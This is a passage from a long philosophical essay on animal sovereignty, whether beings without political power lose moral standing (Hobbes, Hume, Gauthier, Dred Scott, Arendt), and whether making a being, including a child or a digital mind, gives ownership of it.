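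None of the three rights in the declaration requires such a territory. Indonesia could respect all three by banning the killing, capture and torture of orangutans, and still make the law in their forests. Justifying a territory requires evidence that apes run their own affairs. Some exists for chimpanzees, which form coalitions over food and power and organise group crossings of dangerous rivers. Such evidence is harder to find for orangutans, which mostly forage alone.

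Gregory Tague argues for ape sovereignty on different grounds in *An Ape Ethic and the Question of Personhood*, an essay in The Montreal Review. He claims that apes have earned sovereignty over tropical forests by maintaining them. Orangutans, for example, spread seeds in their droppings and open gaps in the canopy that let new plants grow. He adds that they reached Indonesia about a million years before early humans did. But maintaining a place is not the same as governing it. Tague himself compares the apes' work to that of beavers and earthworms, and few people would say that earthworms are sovereign over a field. The work these animals do is still a good reason for others to leave them where they live.

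### Citizens, denizens and sovereigns

The fullest case for animal sovereignty is *Zoopolis* (2011) by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who answered their critics in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013). They argue that every sentient animal has rights because of its moral standing, above all the right not to be killed or harmed for human benefit. Under this right, according to a review of the book in the French online magazine La Vie des idées, nobody may kill a baboon for its organs, even to save five people. Donaldson and Kymlicka add political rights that depend on an animal's relationship to human society.

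| Animals | Examples | Status | What the status adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domesticated | Dogs, chickens | Citizens | A home in human society, a share in the public good, a say through human representatives, and health care |
| Liminal (wild, but living among people) | Crows, mice | Denizens | A right to stay, without the full benefits and duties of citizens |
| Wild | Swift foxes, reef fish | Members of sovereign communities | A territory that humans may not colonise or rule |

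In this scheme, a dog and a wolf have the same moral standing, but the dog is a citizen and the wolf belongs to a sovereign community. So moral standing cannot be what makes the wolf's community sovereign. In a 2013 lecture, Kymlicka and Donaldson said they wanted to get beyond a forty-year debate almost entirely about animals' intrinsic moral status.

*Zoopolis* makes sovereignty depend on competence. A community is competent if it can respond to the challenges it faces and give its members a social setting in which they can grow and flourish. Donaldson and Kymlicka think wild animals are competent, because they have evolved to find food, raise young and cope with predators without human help. Wild animals also tend to avoid people, which suggests they don't want to be managed.

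Horta points out in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013) that the sovereignty Donaldson and Kymlicka attribute to wild animals is mainly external. They do not think that animals know they belong to sovereign communities or have a duty to obey them. In Hohfeld's terms, the community has an immunity from human rule and a claim against invasion, but it may have no member with the power to make law.

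The practical demands on humans are large. Donaldson and Kymlicka would allow no further building, roads or mining in wild territory, and would end pollution that crosses into it. The human population could grow only as far as already developed areas could sustainably support it. Humans could still rescue an individual animal, or stop a plague that threatened to wipe out an ecosystem. They could not reorganise the food chain, even by giving hungry animals both food and contraceptives to keep their population from outgrowing the supply.

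### Early death in the wild

Horta thinks this picture of competent communities comes from looking at healthy adult mammals. Biologists distinguish K-strategists, such as elephants, which have few young and look after them, from r-strategists, such as most fish and frogs, which have many young and invest little in each. Most animals are r-strategists. In a stable population, on average only one offspring per parent survives to replace it, so if a pair of frogs has two thousand young, about two will replace their parents and the rest will starve, be eaten or die in some other way.

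Horta argues that if competence means that individual members can grow and flourish, most wild animals are living in failed states, and that the survival of the species doesn't help the frogs that die. He also rejects the comparison with human conquest. The Nazi invasion of Poland was wrong, he says, because the invaders wanted to benefit themselves at the Poles' expense, whereas people who feed starving animals are trying to help them. And if dogs can live well while depending on humans, as *Zoopolis* says, he sees no reason why dependence should be bad for deer.

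Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that ending predation would mean keeping wild animals in something like a zoo. To stop falcons eating songbirds, people would have to separate them and control where they fly and how they breed. It can be right to restrain a drunk man who is walking towards a cliff, but he gets his freedom back afterwards, whereas captive wild animals often keep trying to escape for years. Donaldson and Kymlicka also point out that some countries have murder rates almost a hundred times higher than others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer.

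The zoo argument is a good one against separating predators from prey with any method now available. The Honduras comparison is weaker, because most Hondurans survive to adulthood. If nearly every child in a country starved within weeks of birth, few people would think its sovereignty was a reason to refuse help. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that many r-strategists have little chance of a flourishing life, which is hard to reconcile with a test of competence that refers to individual members.

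How bad the situation is depends partly on how many of these short-lived animals can suffer. If newly hatched fish feel nothing, their deaths are not a humanitarian catastrophe, however many die. But even if Horta is right about the suffering, it gives humans a reason to help without giving them a right to govern, just as a country that sends famine relief to another does not become its government.

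The two sides also disagree less in practice than in theory. Horta wants humans to spend the coming years learning how to help safely, and for now to give only the kinds of help that *Zoopolis* already allows, such as vaccination and rescue. Cormier and Rossi (2018), in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, likewise deny that communities unable to deal with massive predation are competent in the sense that sovereignty requires. They still favour generally leaving wild animals alone, because people know too little to be confident that intervening would not make things worse.

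### What counts as a community

A sovereign community needs members, but it is difficult to say who belongs to an animal community. Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, observes that many species share any piece of land, so no one species can have sovereignty over it. But if the community includes them all, its members have little in common. On the African savannah, for example, cheetahs survive by killing gazelles. Horta adds that a political community must have someone to make its decisions. Some herds have leaders who decide where to migrate, but many animals live alone or in groups that make no collective decisions.

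Cochrane also doubts that all the members would want to preserve the community as it is. A starving or diseased animal might be much better off if humans changed the conditions it lives in. And if sovereignty protected communities from invasion, humans might have to intervene when one group of chimpanzees attacked another to take its territory.

Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that we should first ask what sovereignty is for and then give it to whatever unit serves that purpose, rather than start by looking for ready-made communities, as their critics do. They think its purpose is to protect ways of life that depend on a particular territory against conquest, displacement and foreign rule. Predators and prey in the same habitat are enemies, but they are all harmed if humans drain the marsh or bulldoze the forest. Human citizens need not like one another either, and people have often built states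 where no united nation existed.

They give a similar answer to Cochrane's objection that animals ignore borders. Wildebeest follow the same routes each year and large predators keep to territories of a certain size, so people can map the areas these animals need.

This is a convincing reason to protect habitats, but it changes what "sovereignty" means. The frogs and herons in a marsh make no laws, so they can be sovereign only in the sense that outsiders must keep out. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that the stronger idea, that animals direct their own lives, suits social K-strategists better than most other animals. So an elephant herd might govern itself in some real sense, while the frogs' "sovereignty" would be a form of protection. If sovereignty is a way to protect animals, we have to compare it with other ways of protecting them.

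### Protection without sovereignty

Cochrane objects to any theory that gives animals different rights because of the groups they belong to. He thinks each animal's rights should depend mainly on its own capacities and interests. He argued earlier that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, but they still have interests in health, safety and a suitable place to live. A dog's right to a safe place to live may mean a place in someone's home, while an owl's may mean a protected wood. He also thinks wild animals should have human representatives in politics, because human decisions about farming, fishing and fuel affect them. If dropping medicine into a waterhole would cheaply save a herd from a painful death, he thinks we should do it whether or not the herd belongs to our society.

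Bernd Ladwig argued in *Against Wild Animal Sovereignty* (2015) that we can protect wild animals' interests without making the animals sovereign. This is plausible for most species. A deer needs woodland, food and freedom from hunters, and it makes no difference to it whether the wood is legally a nature reserve or a foreign territory.

But it may make a difference to the humans. Donaldson and Kymlicka fear that if people weigh animals' interest in a habitat against their own interest in using it, the animals will keep losing. They compare this with the European colonisation of the Americas, which its defenders often justified by saying that everyone had a right to move freely over the earth. A right to roam the whole world is also useless to a fish that can live only on one kind of reef. The fish needs a right to that reef that outweighs people's wish to develop it. Cochrane's right to safe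 residency could be made that strong, but he allows such rights to be outweighed, so the fish's protection would depend on who weighs the competing interests.

The dispute about groups has continued. Raffael Fasel's *More Equal than Others* proposes awarding fundamental legal rights by species membership. Cochrane's *In defence of sentient rights* (2026) responds in favour of rights based on sentience.

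An alternative is to give animals property. John Hadley's *Nonhuman Animal Property* (2005) proposed that wild animals should have property rights in the territory they use to meet their needs, with human guardians to negotiate for them. Karen Bradshaw's *Wildlife as Property Owners* (2020) proposed that trustees should hold land for the animals that live on it. The great advantage of property over sovereignty is that an owner doesn't need to be competent or belong to a political community. A baby can inherit a house, and her trustees can stop strangers from moving in. But an owner is still subject to the state, which can regulate her land or even force her to sell it. The animals would also depend heavily on their guardians, whom they couldn't dismiss for making a bad bargain.

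Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, takes a position between property and full sovereignty. He thinks calling wild animals sovereign stretches the concept too far and obscures how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming them. His model is the protected state, which relies on a stronger state for its security. This model describes the position of wild animals more accurately, since a wolf pack needs a human government to keep out a mining company.

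### A forest and a housing estate

Suppose a council wants to clear a forest on the edge of a town to build five hundred houses. Deer, owls and frogs live there, and people rarely go in.

Donaldson and Kymlicka would forbid the council to build in the forest, because it is wild territory. The council would have to build on land that people already occupy, even if this costs more or means flats instead of houses. If the forest were a small wood in the middle of the town, full of crows and mice, the animals would be denizens and clearing it would not be an invasion, but the council would still have no right to kill them to build houses. Goodin and colleagues' proposal would not protect either wood, because no apes live there.

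Cochrane thinks the answer depends on the interests at stake. If the houses were holiday homes, the animals' need for somewhere safe to live would probably be decisive. If the houses were for homeless families, no other site was available, and a similar forest nearby could support the animals, the council might be justified in going ahead. Ladwig's approach also allows for a strong right to habitat without treating the council as an invader.

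Under Hadley's proposal, the council would have to negotiate with the animals' guardian, who might accept a smaller estate that left the owls their nesting trees and the deer a route to water. Under Bradshaw's proposal, a trustee would hold the land and could refuse to sell it, or could perhaps exchange it for a larger forest elsewhere. If the forest were one of Hooley's protectorates, the state would have a duty to protect it from the council.

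Horta would count the pain and death that the bulldozers caused against the plan, but he does not think it bad in itself that fewer frogs would hatch there afterwards, since most of them would have had short and painful lives. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that even if it would have been better for an animal never to exist, killing it now is not necessarily good for it.

Now suppose the only animals in the forest are sheep that a farmer put there last week. They can suffer as much as the deer could, and the council may not kill them either. But on Donaldson and Kymlicka's view the sheep are citizens, so the council could probably build the houses if it found them another good pasture. The deer had a claim to be left in that forest because they lived apart from people, fed themselves and depended on the place, and none of this is true of the sheep.

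## Whether beings without political power lose their moral standing

The deer and the sheep in that forest cannot vote, sue the council or stop a bulldozer. This is a reason to doubt that they govern anything. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and David Gauthier went further, and each made at least part of what others owe a being depend on power, though they had different kinds of power in mind. Courts and governments have also treated people they shut out of politics as though nobody owed them anything.

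### Hobbes on common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that where there is no common power there is no law, and where there is no law there is no injustice. A common power is a ruler strong enough to make everyone keep the rules. Hobbes defined injustice as breaking a covenant, or binding agreement. If two farmers agree to help with each other's harvest but neither has started work, the agreement stops binding them as soon as one has good reason to think the other will cheat. Only a ruler who punishes cheats can remove this fear, so without one people have no secure agreements to break. Where there is no ruler, everyone also has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. In Hohfeld's terms this right is a liberty and not a claim, so a man who takes his neighbour's corn does no injustice, and neither does the neighbour who takes it back.

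On this argument, neither the strong nor the weak have claims of justice until there is a ruler. After that, even people with no power of their own have them. If a neighbour takes a widow's cow, the law is on her side even if she has never had any political power. She has no similar claim against the sovereign, because Hobbes held that subjects have authorised everything their sovereign does, so he can act wickedly towards her but not unjustly.

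Hobbes could largely ignore extreme weakness because he thought people were roughly equal, in that even the weakest man could kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of friends. His argument therefore has little bearing on a being that could never threaten anyone.

### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume considered beings without political power in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He used "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises, and argued that these rules bind us only because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will keep them alive without asking whose it is.

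He then imagined a species that lives among us and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought we would be bound "by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing. Rules of property are useful between people who can make trouble for each other, which these creatures could not do. If one of them built a hut and a human being wanted it, the creature would have to move out.

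Hume's argument shows at most that powerless creatures would lose justice and property, not that they would lose moral standing. He says that we would be bound to treat them gently, so someone who tortured one for fun would be doing wrong. The compassion he describes is for the creatures, and it would make little sense if their pain did not matter, although one could read the duty as a duty to be humane people rather than a duty to the creatures themselves.

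Even the half of the claim that Hume supports is doubtful. The creatures can reason, so secure property would be very useful to them. Hume can call it useless only by leaving out their benefit, which he does because he thinks people and creatures this unequal do not form a society. That may explain why the strong would never adopt rules protecting the creatures' property, but it does not show that they would be right not to.

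Hume's first example is animals, which he thinks are plainly in the position of the creatures. He also says that Europeans in the Americas were tempted to imagine that the people they conquered were in it too, and threw off even the restraints of humanity. His third example is women, whom men in many nations have reduced to something like slavery. He calls this a "severe tyranny" and says that women usually escape it through their charm and skill in persuasion. But if women's property rights depended on their influence over men, a wife whose husband disliked her would have a weaker right to her own earnings than one whose husband adored her.

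### Nothing to bargain with

Gauthier went further, because his theory has no separate duty of humanity. He summarised the theory in a part of *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that is reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). He wanted to show that even someone who cares nothing for other people has reason to accept moral limits. Such a person does better by cooperating than by fighting, and others will cooperate only with people disposed to keep fair agreements. On this view, morality consists of the terms that rational bargainers would accept.

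The terms depend on what each person brings. Suppose two fishermen catch 10 and 20 fish a day when they work alone, and 60 when they share a boat. The first will not accept fewer than 10 fish. He can ask for at most 40, because the second man will leave if he gets fewer than 20. The difference, 30, is the first man's stake. The second man could get anything from 20 to 50, so his stake is also 30. Gauthier's rule is that the largest concession anyone makes, as a proportion of that person's stake, should be as small as possible. Here each man gives up half his stake, so the first gets 25 fish and the second 35. Any other division of the 60 would make one of them give up more than half.

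Suppose a woman who cannot fish lives on the same beach. She catches nothing alone and adds nothing to the men's catch, so if she asked for even one fish, they would do better without her. Her stake is therefore zero, and she gets nothing from the bargain. One of the men may feed her because he is fond of her, but if neither man is fond of her, the theory gives them no reason to feed her.

Gauthier accepted this kind of result. He wrote that people benefit from horses but do not cooperate with them, and that when two parties are very unequal, the stronger may gain most by coercing the weaker and would have no reason to refrain. His theory forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's before they bargain, but this rule applies only between beings who can hope to gain from cooperating, so it does not protect those too weak to offer such a gain. Gauthier acknowledged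 that disabled people whose care costs more than they can ever produce pose a problem for the theory. He did not think old people did, since they have earned their care by working earlier.

Eggers points out in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that the contractarian agreement is purely hypothetical, so nobody falls outside morality just because she cannot expressly consent. A baby's inability to sign an agreement does not exclude it, since nobody else signed one either. The ability to consent is not enough for inclusion, since the woman on the beach could sign whatever the men liked and still be left out.

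Bargaining power is also different from political power. Enslaved people in the American South had no vote and almost no legal rights, but the cotton they picked made other people rich. Gauthier argued that someone whose work has been stolen will not willingly keep a bargain based on the theft, which gives an employer some reason to deal fairly with workers. A slaveholder with enough guards and dogs has less reason to do so, because he does not need willing workers.

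Gauthier's defenders can say that he never told anyone to mistreat the weak. People who love a disabled child have good reason to care for him, and Gauthier asked only what we can justify to people who love nobody. But this defense limits what his theory can establish. Suppose no argument will persuade a complete egoist to feed the child. The child then lacks a claim to food only if an egoist must have reason to accept every moral claim, and most people would sooner reject that requirement than deny the child's claim.

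### Contribution and need

In a 1990 article that Farrelly also reprints in part, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguishes two views of justice. Under "justice as reciprocity", a being has rights only if it can contribute to other people's good or, in a version that Buchanan finds in Hume, only if it can harm them. Buchanan calls these abilities strategic capacities, because a being can use them to influence people who care only about themselves. Under "subject-centered" justice, a being's basic rights depend on its other features, such as its needs or its capacity to reason.

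Buchanan argues that if all moral rights depended on reciprocity, using people who cannot contribute to test the effect of bullets on human tissue would violate nobody's rights. He also objects that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A man with dyslexia and a mild learning disability may be unable to hold most jobs in a society that relies on written contracts, but might do well as a hunter. People with more ability may prefer the more complicated arrangement because they benefit more from it. Choosing between the two arrangements is a question of justice, since the choice determines who will be able to contribute. Reciprocity cannot answer that question because it applies only once we know who the contributors are.

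The same problem arises with political power. If a law bars women from the professions, they will earn less than men and contribute less in taxes. Men who then say that women contribute too little to deserve equal rights are relying on a fact they created.

Reciprocity still matters to justice. If five neighbours dig a well and a sixth refuses to help, the five may well be entitled to charge him for water. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, puts reciprocity at the core of a just society but holds that, like any other principle, it is only one element of justice. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, suggests that we owe a fair share of the benefits of cooperation to people who would do the same for us if they could, because fair sharing creates a relationship between equals. Someone who could do her part and refuses is not treating the others as equals, but a severely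 disabled man who cannot work shows no disrespect. Lister also thinks some duties do not depend on reciprocity at all. In his view, we may not torture a captured torturer for some small benefit, even though he would have tortured us, and we must save a drowning stranger if it is easy to do so, even if he would have let us drown.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum traced the mistake to the idea of the contract itself. Social contract theories imagine people choosing rules for their common life, and tend to assume that the rules are for the same people who choose them. Nussbaum argued that who chooses the rules and whom they are for are separate questions. A girl with a severe mental disability may be unable to help design a health service, but that is no reason to design it without her in mind. Nussbaum's own theory gives every human being a claim to the conditions of a dignified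 life, including health, play and affection, and extends similar claims to animals. Gauthier would ask why a selfish person, unmoved by appeals to dignity, should accept any of this. But Nussbaum's distinction between the two questions does not rely on her list of entitlements. Parents choose a school for their child's sake, so people can make rules for the benefit of someone who had no part in making them.

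### A people disarmed overnight

We can test whether moral standing depends on power by changing a people's power and nothing else. Suppose two neighbouring peoples are equally strong and have agreed not to raid each other. One night a fire destroys all of one people's weapons. The next morning they have the same needs, memories and plans, but their neighbours could now take everything they have. If moral standing depended on the power to resist, their neighbours would owe them less than before.

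Hume could reply that his creatures are naturally and permanently weak, whereas the disarmed people may find allies or make new weapons. Gauthier could add that they still have goods to trade. Neither reply would apply if they could never rearm and robbing them gained the neighbours more than trading with them. Gauthier discussed a similar case about purple people and green people. As Buchanan describes it, if the purples can gain from the greens without doing them any good, morality does not limit what the purples may do to the greens. Most of us would say instead that the fire gave the neighbours an opportunity to do wrong, and that the disarmed people now need their claim more than before.

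Gauthier's followers might say that we should not trust this reaction, because we learned it in societies where people are roughly equal and nearly always benefit from cooperating. That may explain why we feel it so strongly, but we feel it just as strongly about babies, who have never been anyone's equal in strength.

The test also applies to beings that gain power. If a burglar acquires a gun, the householder has a new reason to obey him, but the burglar matters no more than before. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) mention a similar case among the very tentative proposals in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They note that, on contractarian views, AI systems that are able to greatly help or harm us, or might become able to, "may have an elevated moral status". Alternatively, these systems' interests might count for more in the hypothetical contract that settles the rules.

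Beings without political power do seem to lose their moral standing if contribution or threat is the basis of morality. But then two systems with the same experiences and goals could differ in status only because one had access to a power grid. Bostrom and Shulman also give a simpler reason to seek terms with powerful AI systems, which is that a cooperative scheme seems more promising if it reflects the systems' strengths. This is a reason of prudence, like the householder's, and does not require us to think a powerful system matters more than a weak one.

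### Dred Scott

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the United States Supreme Court linked exclusion from citizenship to a denial of rights. Dred Scott was an enslaved man whose owner had taken him to live in Illinois and in a northern territory where slavery was illegal. After returning to Missouri, Scott sued for his freedom. The case reached the federal courts as a dispute between citizens of different states, so it could proceed only if Scott was a citizen.

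Chief Justice Roger Taney held that no descendant of Africans brought to America and sold as slaves could be a citizen under the Constitution, even if free. He claimed that when the Constitution was written, white people had long regarded Black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He concluded that the framers could not have meant to count them as citizens.

Taney presented the claim that Black people had no rights as a report of what people used to think, and said it was not the Court's job to decide whether the old laws were just. He argued from that past belief to the conclusion that Black people were not citizens, which kept Scott from claiming his freedom in a federal court. He did not argue that people without political power have no moral standing. The denial of rights and the denial of citizenship helped support each other, and Taney never had to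 defend the belief he started from.

Taney accepted that women and children were citizens although they could not vote, which is a counterexample to the idea that people need political power to have legal rights. Justice Benjamin Curtis disputed Taney's history in his dissent. He pointed out that free Black men had been able to vote in five states before the Constitution existed, so some of them had belonged to the people who adopted it.

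The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, overturned the ruling on citizenship by making nearly everyone born in the country a citizen. It also forbids any state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. A foreign student in Ohio has that protection although she is not a citizen and cannot vote there.

### The right to have rights

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany and was stateless for more than a decade, thought that human rights were much less secure than they looked. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she described the people whom European governments stripped of citizenship or drove out between the wars. Declarations of the rights of man had said that people have these rights simply because they are human, but when the stateless had only their humanity to appeal to, no government would protect them. Arendt noticed that a stateless man could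 sometimes improve his legal position by committing a theft, because an accused thief got a lawyer and a hearing, while a refugee could be locked up without a trial.

Hannah Arendt concluded that people need a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to an organised community that judges them by what they do and say. Seyla Benhabib explains in *The Rights of Others* (2004) that the phrase uses the word "right" in two ways. The "rights" are legal ones, such as a right to a trial, which depend on a state. The "right" to have them is a moral claim to membership, which cannot depend on membership because the people who need it are not members of any such community.

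Arendt sometimes wrote as though there were no rights before membership. She said that we are not born equal but become equal by belonging to a group that guarantees its members equal rights. If she meant that moral claims also begin with the group, she could not explain what was wrong with expelling people from it. A government would wrong a man only while it was taking away his citizenship, and afterward it would owe him nothing. Her anger on behalf of the stateless makes more sense if they still had a moral claim that every country was ignoring.

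### Having standing and having it protected

Arendt's evidence supports the claim that powerless people's moral standing often goes unprotected. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they have no standing, since there would then be nothing to protect. If a thief takes a bicycle from an unlocked shed, the missing lock helps explain the theft but does not make the bicycle his. A builder without immigration papers may be unable to sue for unpaid wages because he would risk deportation, but his employer still owes him the money. In Hohfeld's terms, he has the claim but lacks a safe way to use the legal power that would enforce it.

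What happened to Scott and to the stateless is therefore consistent with separating moral standing from the right to rule. But their history is also the strongest practical objection to relying on that separation. People who are told that they matter but may not govern have to trust those who do, and rulers have often given them good reason not to. In 1820 the utilitarian James Mill argued that a country could safely deny women the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included their own. At the time, English law gave a husband his wife's earnings. His son John Stuart Mill came to disagree, writing in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people's interests are safe from neglect only when they can stand up for themselves and usually do.

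Like the republican argument about living at another's mercy, this objection links standing to political power through the need for protection. Adults may need a share in power because nothing else will protect them reliably, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers them kindness instead of a vote.

A baby could not use a vote to protect herself, so other people's votes have to protect her. The economist Grant Miller found in 2008 that when American states gave women the vote, politicians quickly spent more on public health and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent.

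Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create a digital mind on a private computer, imprison it there and mistreat it without anyone else knowing. They suggest that societies may need something like child protection services for such minds, perhaps with an AI inspector that searches the computer, reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else it found.

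## Creation: whether making a being gives ownership of it

Someone who keeps a digital mind on a private computer might turn an inspector away on the grounds that he built the mind himself, so it is his. People have reasoned in the same way about children, and about God's ownership of the human race. The view that children are their parents' property is called proprietarianism, and most contemporary philosophers reject it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*. But it is harder to say what is wrong with the reasoning, since it seems to work well enough for chairs:

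1. I made this.
2. Whoever makes a thing owns it.
3. So this is mine.

The second step is too simple even for furniture. A carpenter paid to build a table from a customer's wood does not own the table. Making something gives ownership only if nobody else has a better claim to the materials, the work or the result. When the result is a child, the child may also have a claim to it.

### Kings as fathers

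In seventeenth-century England, Filmer based a theory of government on the power of fathers. In *Patriarcha* (written around 1640), he argued that Adam ruled his children because he was their father, and his grandchildren as head of the whole family, and that this power passed to his heirs. He held that kings are the heirs of the first fathers, or must be treated as if they were, though he knew they are not literally the fathers of their subjects. He concluded that a king has a father's power over his people, and that no people was ever free to choose its rulers. In *Observations upon Aristotle's Politiques* (1652), he claimed that a son, a subject and a slave were at first the same thing, and that a father could sell his children.

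Filmer barely explained why begetting a child should give anyone such power. Franklin-Hall's *Creation and Authority* (2012) traces the debate to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who asserted in 1625 that parents acquire rights over their children by begetting them. Hobbes complained that people treated this as self-evident. The German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf suggested that parents acquire these rights because they resemble God in bringing a new person into existence.

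John Locke attacked the argument in this form in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), in the chapter *Of Adam’s Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood*. He first replied that giving someone a thing does not always include a right to take it back. For example, an aunt who gives her nephew a bicycle may not reclaim it when he annoys her. Locke then denied that parents give life at all. A ploughman who fathers a child does not know how an eye works and could not mend one, and Locke thought that most fathers want only to satisfy an appetite when they conceive a child. He concluded that God is the only maker of living things, because only God designs and understands them.

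Two further replies would work even if parents did make their children. The mother contributes at least as much as the father, since the child grows inside her and is formed from her body, so the father could at most share his absolute power with her. Filmer's theory also contradicts itself about anyone who is both a parent and a child. As Locke pointed out, Adam's son Seth would be the absolute lord of his own children because he fathered them, and also Adam's slave because Adam fathered him.

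### Makers who understand their work

Locke's point about ignorance does not challenge the principle that makers own what they make. He says that someone who could fashion a living creature and put a soul into it might have "some pretence to destroy his own workmanship". "Pretence" then meant a claim, though not always a good one, so Locke may not have meant a full right. But Franklin-Hall also quotes an early essay in which Locke says nobody will deny that a potter may smash the pot he has shaped. Locke thought we belong to God for much the same reason.

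Locke's test would not protect anyone whose maker understood the work. A couple might conceive a son naturally and then design a daughter gene by gene, knowing what each gene does. On Locke's test, they might have a claim to destroy the daughter but not the son, although both children are equally afraid of dying. An engineer who designed an artificial mind part by part would have a similar claim. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) note in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people can also create AI by training a network or running an evolutionary algorithm. A developer who does this may understand the result no better than ordinary parents understand their child. The mind's freedom would then depend on the developer's ignorance, and the mind would lose it once researchers worked out how it thinks.

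Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* raises other difficulties. If people own only what they fully understand how to make, a farmer does not own the trees he plants and waters, though Locke treats farming as a standard way to acquire property. Locke cannot say instead that human beings cannot be owned, because he thinks God owns them. He also cannot say that God's ownership rules out anyone else's, since God made the trees too and farmers would then own nothing.

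Franklin-Hall argues that Nozick misread Locke, who distinguished creating from producing. On this reading, only God creates. A farmer produces a tree by working on what God has already created, and parents produce a child in much the same way, so neither has a creator's rights. Producers have rights only within God's law, which lets people use trees but does not let rational beings exploit one another, even if one "made" the other.

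This argument is much better than the one Nozick criticised, and it would also apply to the engineer, since he did not create the silicon he works with. But it denies him ownership of the artificial mind only by making God its owner. Franklin-Hall warns that anyone who wants to use Locke's account without its theology has to find another reason why makers do not own the beings they make.

### Mothers who own everybody

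Nozick's own theory, which does not rely on God, faces a similar problem. He held that people own themselves, and that whoever makes something from materials he is entitled to use is entitled to the product. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that these ideas together make everyone somebody's property:

1. Each person owns herself, including her body and her labour.
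2. So she owns whatever she makes by her labour from materials that nobody else has a claim to.
3. Every person is something that a mother made in this way, from food, her own body and sperm that a man gave or sold her.
4. So every person belongs to a mother, and nobody owns herself.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, on which the second depends. A mother owns what her body makes only if she owns her body. But if the conclusion is true, her body belongs to her mother, whose body belongs to her own mother, and so on. Filmer's theory had the same problem in the case of Seth.

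Hicks (2020), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, examines the two most common replies: that mothers do not make their children, and that the rule about labour has an exception. The first reply has some appeal because a pregnant woman does not assemble a baby as a joiner assembles a cupboard, but an orchard keeper can own apples without assembling them. The philosopher Lawrence Becker doubted that any difference between the labour of cultivating a garden and the labour of having and raising a child could explain why only the vegetables become property.

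The other reply, which makes an exception for persons, is better, but it gives up the principle that making something is enough to own it. If labour makes me the owner of a cupboard but not of a person, then ownership depends on what the thing is as well as on who made it. *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory* (Andersson 2007) states Okin's objection in a weaker form, in which the mother owns her child at least until the child develops certain capacities. If these are the capacities of a person, babies would still be property. To protect babies, the exception must cover beings that have full moral status before they can reason or plan.

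For beings with some lesser moral standing, the exception may be only partial. The law lets a farmer own and sell a calf but forbids him to torture it, so he has fewer rights over it than over a tractor. Even if he still has too many rights over the calf, the example shows that ownership can include fewer rights as the standing of the thing owned increases. Full ownership includes a liberty to destroy, which a maker has only if he has no duty to the being not to destroy it. So a maker who claims full ownership must first show that the being has no claim to its life, and the fact that he made it is no evidence of that.

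### Kant on begetting

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that a free being cannot be a product, because we cannot conceive of how a physical process could produce a being with freedom. He concludes that parents may not destroy their child as though they had made it, treat it as property, or abandon it. He notes that the same puzzle arises for God, since it is hard to understand how a creature could act freely if its creator caused everything it does.

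Most people who think that human choices have physical causes will not accept Kant's metaphysics, but they can still keep the moral part of his view. If a child can set her own aims, her parents may not use her merely for theirs, whether or not science can explain how she gained that ability.

Kant still gave parents some rights that resemble an owner's. If a stranger takes their child, parents may take it back against its will, much as they could recover a stolen horse. But they cannot sell the child, and their right to manage its life ends when it grows up. So parents can have a strong right against outsiders without owning the child, and most legal systems treat custody the same way.

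### Whether God owns us

Defenders of divine ownership have an answer to some of these objections. On the traditional view, God made the world from nothing, so nobody else could have had a claim to the materials, as someone might to a carpenter's wood or a mother's food. God also keeps creatures in existence from one moment to the next, which no carpenter does for a table. If making a person could ever give ownership of that person, it would do so in God's case.

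In *Morality and Religion Reconsidered* (1974), the American philosopher Baruch Brody suggested that God's ownership might explain why people should obey God. We should generally respect an owner's wishes about his property, and if God made us, we may be his property. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates similarly says that people should not kill themselves because they are possessions of the gods. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne based the duty to obey God partly on gratitude. He thought that children owe some obedience to the parents who gave them life and raised them, and that people owe God far more than children owe their parents. He also thought that whoever made the land, water and everything else we use may set conditions on our using it, but that this right to command has limits.

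Swinburne's point about land and water is probably the strongest of these, but it concerns hosting people rather than creating them, and would work just as well if somebody else had made them. Locke noticed a gap in the argument from gratitude. He says in the *Second Treatise* that a man may owe a benefactor more than he can ever repay without the benefactor gaining any right to make laws for him. If a stranger pulls a woman out of a river, she owes him thanks and perhaps a great deal of help, but he has no right to choose her career.

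Brody's argument is harder to answer, because it would make disobedience a kind of misuse of someone else's property. But a table has no duty to respect the carpenter's wishes. If a woman has such a duty, she is someone God can give reasons to, and we still need to know why her body belongs to God and not to her. Saying that God made it assumes that makers own what they make, which is the principle in dispute.

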